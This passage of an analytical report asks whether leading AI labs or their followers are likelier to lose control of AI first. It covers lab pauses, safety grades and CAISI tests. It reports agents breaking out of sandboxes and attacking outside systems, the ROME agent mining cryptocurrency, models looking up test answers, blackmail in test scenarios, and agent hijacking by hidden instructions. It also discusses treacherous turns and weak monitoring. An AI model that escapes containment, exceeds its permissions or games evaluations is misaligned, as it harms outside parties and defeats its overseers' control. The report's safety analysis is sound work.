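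OpenAI's first pauses came after its agents had attacked somebody, and they were partial, since smaller training runs and product work continued. But the company did more than fix the fault that caused the attack. On 7 August it slowed work on GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the attack, because it could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's highest level of cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) called this possibly the first time a leading company had committed to slowing one of its models over such concerns.

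The August and September pauses lasted about 25 days in all, roughly half of a typical seven-week lead. Between them, on 3 September, OpenAI began releasing Astra, which scored highest on Epoch's index. A company near the front can apparently stop some of its training for a few weeks without dropping out of the leading group. That is encouraging if a few weeks are enough to correct a problem, but it could also mean that the pauses were too limited to have much effect.

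OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A leading company's tests found a fault before customers had the model, and the company acted on the result. But withholding a model from customers does not protect against dangers that arise during internal deployment, and it is not publicly known whether staff went on using this one.

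Neither company paused for long. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 were both in the public rankings by 17 November, at most seven weeks after the planned release of GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor. By December, OpenAI had been training its most capable models again for two months. Some restrictions remained. OpenAI had moved this training offline, and Anthropic had cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations. On 3 December, Verma (2026) argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the companies had quickly imposed restrictions, but that their ability to detect a loss of control had not kept pace with AI's capabilities.

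### Can a company fix faults it does not know about?

A leading company might use its own models to do alignment research. Anthropic tried this in August 2026, when it had AI agents called automated alignment researchers work on ten target failures and compared them with 28 human researchers. If agents can do this work well, the company with the best model and the most computing power has an advantage that competitors can't match by hiring researchers.

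However, somebody had to identify the ten failures before the agents could work on them. Suppose a model has 40 serious faults and its developer knows of ten. Agents that fixed all ten would get a perfect score and leave 30 faults in place. They would get the same score if the model had only ten faults, so the score cannot distinguish a safe model from one with many undiscovered problems. A better test would hide faults from the agents and count how many they found. In a version of this, standard alignment tests failed to distinguish the deliberately misaligned Hacker-Opus from Anthropic's ordinary models.

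OpenAI's work on Astra has the same weakness. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But in AISI's simulation, which offered a different way to cheat, Astra attempted attacks on software suppliers far more often than Sol. OpenAI had apparently corrected the behaviour it knew about without correcting the general tendency, though differences between the two set-ups could also explain part of the difference in results.

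Anthropic has had similar results. It greatly reduced its models' willingness to commit blackmail in a set of well-known test scenarios, but found new kinds of harmful behaviour when it tested models in a wider range of simulated workplaces. Its later models also do better in a reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, though their rate of severely harmful actions is still high. Mythos 5 took such an action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

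Most of the 2026 incidents involved reckless pursuit of a task, which companies had already described in earlier models, so better work on familiar problems might have prevented them. Such work is less help against a treacherous turn, where the dangerous behaviour would by definition not have appeared yet.

### Why a company might not use its lead

A company may be able to stop development and still choose not to. Anthropic once promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, replaced that promise. According to Security Careers Help, which reposted *TIME*'s account, Anthropic now commits to delaying development only if it both considers itself the leader and believes the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promises to be more transparent and to match or surpass its competitors'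 safety efforts.

The first condition, a significant lead, would rarely hold. In June, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI were level on Epoch's index, so neither could reasonably have claimed one. The rule would not have required Anthropic to pause even if it had thought the danger was grave. If every company adopted the same rule, none would have to pause during a close race, which *Racing to the Precipice* suggests is the most dangerous kind.

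The rule has a sensible motive, since a company that stops alone may give first place to a less careful rival. In Gan's model, the other labs slow down only partly when one does. Anthropic also did more than its policy required when it froze its training environments in April without first establishing that it was ahead. But outsiders cannot count on a voluntary pause, because it depends on who is managing the company at the time.

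OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on 6 September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer ("An Alien Mind", quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). OpenAI had restarted its largest training run nine days earlier and released Astra three days earlier. These decisions don't quite contradict his warning, since "much longer" leaves some time, and OpenAI did stop again later that month. Still, OpenAI kept going when the person best placed to judge its safeguards thought they would soon be inadequate.

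Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he adds that checking models for misalignment "is starting to get really hard" and will need new techniques. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic because he thought it and OpenAI were racing irresponsibly. OpenAI has lost its head of safety systems and other senior safety staff, according to Axios. Such departures weaken the claim that the leading companies have the best people working on the problem.

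Governments may also discourage restraint. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America could not pause because China would not. The companies do not always welcome outside pressure to be careful, either. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory third-party audits.

### The companies' reply

In August, Anthropic argued that its most capable models did not require a pause like OpenAI's as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Before the month ended, it disclosed that it had paused some of its riskier training anyway. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

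Both companies say that the deeper problem needs coordination. Anthropic distinguishes one company's decisions to put safety before speed from an industry-wide slowdown, and it wants a lawful and verifiable mechanism for arranging such a slowdown as soon as possible. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July asking the US government to support such a mechanism, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*. A company can consistently want everyone to slow down while refusing to do so alone, which answers the charge of hypocrisy fairly well but does not make the company's systems any safer in the meantime.

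The leading companies' most concrete offer is to let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this in September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, with access similar to an employee's, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. METR had staff working inside Anthropic by October. It has also signed an agreement to investigate the company's break-ins, initially for eight weeks, which allows employees to share confidential information with it.

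Rein and Kaufman's work at OpenAI was a useful pilot for such arrangements. In three weeks, the two outsiders found several flaws in a system that OpenAI staff had built and relied on. They worked under much stricter terms than those Altman later promised. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they used company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive details. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

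Companies worry that evaluators could take their secrets to a rival, so some restrictions are likely to remain. Evaluators can help a company notice problems and make it harder for the company to keep quiet about them. But none of the published terms gives evaluators the authority to stop a training run, so managers who are trying to stay ahead still make that decision.

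## Whether less careful followers fail first

Critics of the leader-first view expect one of the companies trailing Anthropic and OpenAI to lose control first. They argue that the leader gets through a dangerous stage because it takes care, and that a follower reaching the same stage some months later fails because it is less careful. Outsiders know much less about these followers than about Anthropic and OpenAI, which have published enough about their failures to be criticised in detail.

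### How careless, and how far behind

The prediction comes true only if the leader survives its head start and a follower then fails before the leader does. The earlier timing formula, which assumes constant hazard rates, shows how much higher the follower's hazard must be. For a follower five and a half months behind to be more likely than the leader to fail first, its monthly hazard must be at least 1.3 times the leader's if the leader's is 2%, 1.9 times if it is 5%, and 6.5 times if it is 10%. If the leader's hazard is above about 12.6% a month, the leader is more likely to fail first however careless the follower is, because it will probably fail before the follower has a comparable system.

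These multiples apply to all the followers combined, so one of them could easily fail first even if none were careless, as in the earlier example with three followers. To show that carelessness is the reason, critics need evidence that the typical follower is more dangerous than the leader was at the same capability.

In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) evaluated a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. It found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Escaping from a company's machines depends heavily on cyber skills, so four months may be the more relevant lag. But the six- and four-month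 figures count from public release, and the American companies had these models internally before that.

### Grades for safety practice

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a US think tank on AI safety, is the best-known comparison of how careful the companies are. Seven experts graded nine companies against absolute standards, using 37 indicators in six areas. The experts included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control, and Robert Trager, who worked on two of the race models described earlier. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

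| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
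| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The three companies with the best grades also usually have the most capable models, as the follower-first view would predict. Further down, the grades track capability less well. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 44% and 42% on CAISI's private software test, a difference well within the margin of error, yet Z.ai's overall score is nearly twice DeepSeek's. Grades can also change quickly. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in about half a year. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, or that a dangerous test result would affect its decision to release a model.

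The index has no grade for Moonshot AI, the Chinese follower whose Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 in July to become the strongest open model.

Some of the gap between leaders and followers reflects how much they disclose. Ten of the 37 indicators are about information sharing, and NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* says that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral objected that the framework doesn't suit how it develops its models, which it lets people download and modify. A company with strict internal controls would still score badly on this index if it published nothing, and a company might score fairly well for excellent written policies that it didn't follow.

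The incidents of 2026 illustrate what such grades cannot measure. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, five weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had the best marks for risk assessment, narrowly ahead of Anthropic. By 3 June an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also broken into an outside system, but Anthropic did not know about it, so no reviewer could have taken it into account. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores are not a certification of how safely a model performs in use. One of the panel's recommendations looks prescient, which was that OpenAI should evaluate the risks of internal deployment before, rather than after, using a model widely inside the company.

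The leaders' poor grades are a bigger problem for the follower-first view. It requires a careful leader, but the best overall grade is a C+. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, which Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. In the timing formula, the followers' low grades suggest that their hazard is a larger multiple of the leader's, but the leader's mediocre grades suggest that its head start may be dangerous too. Nobody knows how to convert a difference of two grade points into a ratio of hazard rates.

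### Misuse, hijacking and loss of control

Government tests measure models directly, which avoids the problem with grading documents. But most of the tests of followers' models concern misuse, where a person gets a model to help with something harmful. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. This is a serious weakness, but it isn't loss of control, because the model is still doing what a person tells it to do.

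Agent hijacking is closer to loss of control. CAISI defines it as an attacker hiding instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a website, to make the agent take harmful actions its user did not want. In a simulated workplace, agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the leading American models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

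A hijacked agent has escaped its user's control but is still under human control, because it is serving the attacker. Hijacking is still relevant to loss of control because the instructions could come from another AI agent, much as agents on OpenAI's message board drew one another into the attack on Hugging Face. Agents that readily accept instructions from unauthorised sources could make this kind of spread worse, so on this measure DeepSeek's agents would have been a poor choice for a company planning to run thousands of them together.

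The gap seems to have narrowed since. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI used in July 2026 succeeded against Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In a second test, where software kept generating new attacks, GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. That test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the instructions, and CAISI had tested a different company's model in 2025, so the results don't establish a trend. But they do make it hard to treat all followers as equally careless. Z.ai has an F for risk assessment, yet its model resists hijacking fairly well.

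In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the most capable models succeeded in six or seven of ten. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks on request. These results are evidence about misuse and about what an escaped copy could do, but not about how likely the model is to attack anyone unprompted. The assessment did not test hijacking.

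### What followers' models have done unprompted

Kimi K3 did go beyond its limits in another test. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* reports that the model was working on a cybersecurity task in a sandbox designed by the UK AI Security Institute. A misconfiguration let it reach the internet, where it found the solution on GitHub. It did not break into anyone's systems. The account comes from Frontier Security, an American company, and neither Moonshot nor the institute had commented when the story was first reported.

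Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, told Bloomberg News that missing guardrails make Kimi K3 "a very good hacking model", according to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. His point concerns misuse, but in the incident itself the model took an unintended shortcut, which the leading companies' models had been doing for longer. When CAISI examined transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up solutions online three times and its o3 once. It found no such cases among the DeepSeek, Alibaba and Anthropic models it tested.

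Four cases are too few to compare rates, but their order fits the leader-first view. OpenAI's models were the first to look up answers, and a Chinese model did so later, once it was capable enough to look for a way out. Kimi K3's behaviour was also milder than that of the American models in the 2026 incidents, which broke into outside organisations. However, many of the American models were unreleased or had reduced safeguards, while anyone could use the version of Kimi K3 that Frontier described. Huang and colleagues' tests, in which a small Alibaba model failed more often than GPT-5.2 in several scenarios, remain better evidence that a weaker model can be riskier.

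### The ROME agent

The best candidate for a follower that ran into trouble before the leader did is the ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team, which is affiliated with Alibaba. Its paper *Let It Flow* (2025) introduces ROME, an open-source agent for programming and similar work. A section on safety data describes how agents took unauthorised actions during reinforcement learning.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the team's training servers. The team first suspected a faulty network setting or an intruder, but the alerts returned at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team checked its records and found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had tried to reach internal systems, opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer, and diverted some of the team's processors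 to mining cryptocurrency. The team had not prompted it to do any of this, and its tasks did not require it.

The paper dates from December 2025, but the team gives no date for the incident. Such papers are often revised after publication, so the passage describing the incident could be slightly newer than the paper. If the passage was in the original version, the incident happened in 2025, before the earliest known break-in by one of Anthropic's models, in January 2026, and well before OpenAI's agents built their first message board in May.

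This is a counterexample to the idea that only the leader's systems are capable enough to cause such trouble. It is weaker evidence that followers fail first, partly because incidents may not be discovered in the order they happen. Alibaba's firewall raised an alarm at the time, while Anthropic took seven months to find its January case. A similar incident at a leading company in 2025 could have gone unnoticed or undisclosed, in which case the leading company would have failed first.

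ROME was well behind the leading models. The team claims that it outperformed models of similar size and approached some larger ones, and some of its training data came from stronger models, including Claude. The follower-first view is about a follower that reaches the same capability as the leader with less care, so ROME should be compared with the leading companies' earlier agents at about its level. If none of those agents behaved like this, that would support the critics, because it would suggest that the leaders' training or isolation was better. But the leading companies may have met the same problem earlier and not disclosed it, in which case ROME only repeated it. The public record doesn't settle which happened.

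The incident was a deviation on Apollo Research's scale because the team reports diverted computing power and higher costs, not lasting damage. In one respect it is more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass their test, but mining cryptocurrency did nothing for ROME's tasks. Gaining resources is also something theorists expect a misaligned system to do. The team calls the actions instrumental side effects of training. But it quotes none of the agent's reasoning, so it is unclear whether the agent wanted the proceeds for anything or had picked up a habit from its training data.

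The team responded by building tasks with hidden security traps and training the model on examples of safe behaviour in them. This is a sensible fix, and more than many followers have disclosed. But like the leaders' own fixes, it targets the kinds of failure the developer already knows about.

### What a follower can learn

Followers have an advantage because they can read about the leader's mistakes. A follower that studied the reports on Hugging Face would know to search for unauthorised channels between agents, remove impossible tasks from its tests and take crashes in shared software seriously. It can also use published monitoring methods, and it benefits automatically from fixes to common software, such as the one for the Brotli flaw that OpenAI's agents found.

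Companies do not seem to learn reliably from each other's failures. *Let It Flow* described agents in training that reached the outside world without permission, and it appeared more than four months before OpenAI's agents began getting round their isolation. If the leaders read the paper, it did not prevent similar trouble at OpenAI or Anthropic. In Kimi K3's case, as in the incidents linked to Irregular, a test environment accidentally had a route to the internet. Companies gain much more from checking their own systems for a fault than from knowing that it has occurred elsewhere.

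Leaders also disclose the least about the causes. OpenAI removed details of how it had trained the main model in the Hugging Face attack, although another developer would need those details to avoid training a similar model. The company had commercial reasons for removing them, and perhaps safety reasons, because they might also help a follower catch up.

Followers can copy a leader's capabilities more easily than its precautions. One method is distillation, training a model on another model's answers. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation from Claude was clearly part of how Moonshot built Kimi K3, though far from the only factor, and puts the model about six months behind the leaders. A follower that distils gets some of the leader's skills sooner, but without the months of tests and mishaps in which the leader learned how its model misbehaves. Some of the leader's safeguards,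 including server filters and agent monitors, can't be distilled because they are not part of the model.

However, distillation may be a poor way to copy the most dangerous skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this limitation could explain why Kimi K3 does worse on cyber tasks than its American rivals. That would make sense if the leaders' filters block most cyber requests, leaving a follower few answers to learn from. In that case, protection against misuse would also delay the follower's most dangerous capabilities.

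Theft has no such limit, since a thief gets all of the model's skills at once but none of the leader's monitoring or experience. A stolen copy of the leader's model is therefore the clearest case where a follower would probably fail first, although the leader arguably lost control of its model when the weights were stolen.

When a follower publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies or switch them off. CAISI notes that people who run such a model on their own machines can get round its safeguards, whatever the developer did. If a copy escaped from a customer's servers, the first loss of control would happen at a third organisation that had trained nothing, rather than at the leader or the follower.

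### If there is no second case

A follower can benefit from coming second only if the earlier failures are mild enough to survive and learn from. If the first real loss of control is strict, which Apollo defines as permanent and of the greatest severity, no follower will be able to study what went wrong. If each loss of control had a one-in-ten chance of being permanent, the world would have a 59% chance of getting through five of them and a 35% chance of getting through ten.

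Small failures might still give enough warning, as ROME's did. But they help developers prevent a large failure only if it has the same cause. No such small failure would precede the treacherous turn that Bostrom described, so the leader would have no useful experience to pass on.

The severity of a loss of control also depends on which developer fails. If a follower lost control of its system, the leader's more capable system could help contain it, but no more capable system would exist to contain the leader's. Followers might therefore fail more often but less disastrously. This is much less reassuring if the follower is only weeks behind or its system's weights are already on thousands of machines.

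If a single failure could be fatal, a careful leader's own caution would not protect it from a follower's mistake, so it would have reason to help competitors be safe by giving them incident reports, monitoring tools and access to models that can inspect theirs. Some of this help would also let competitors catch up faster. Sam McCandlish made this argument to defend Anthropic's redactions, and it applies equally to a safety report that explains in detail how a dangerous model was trained.
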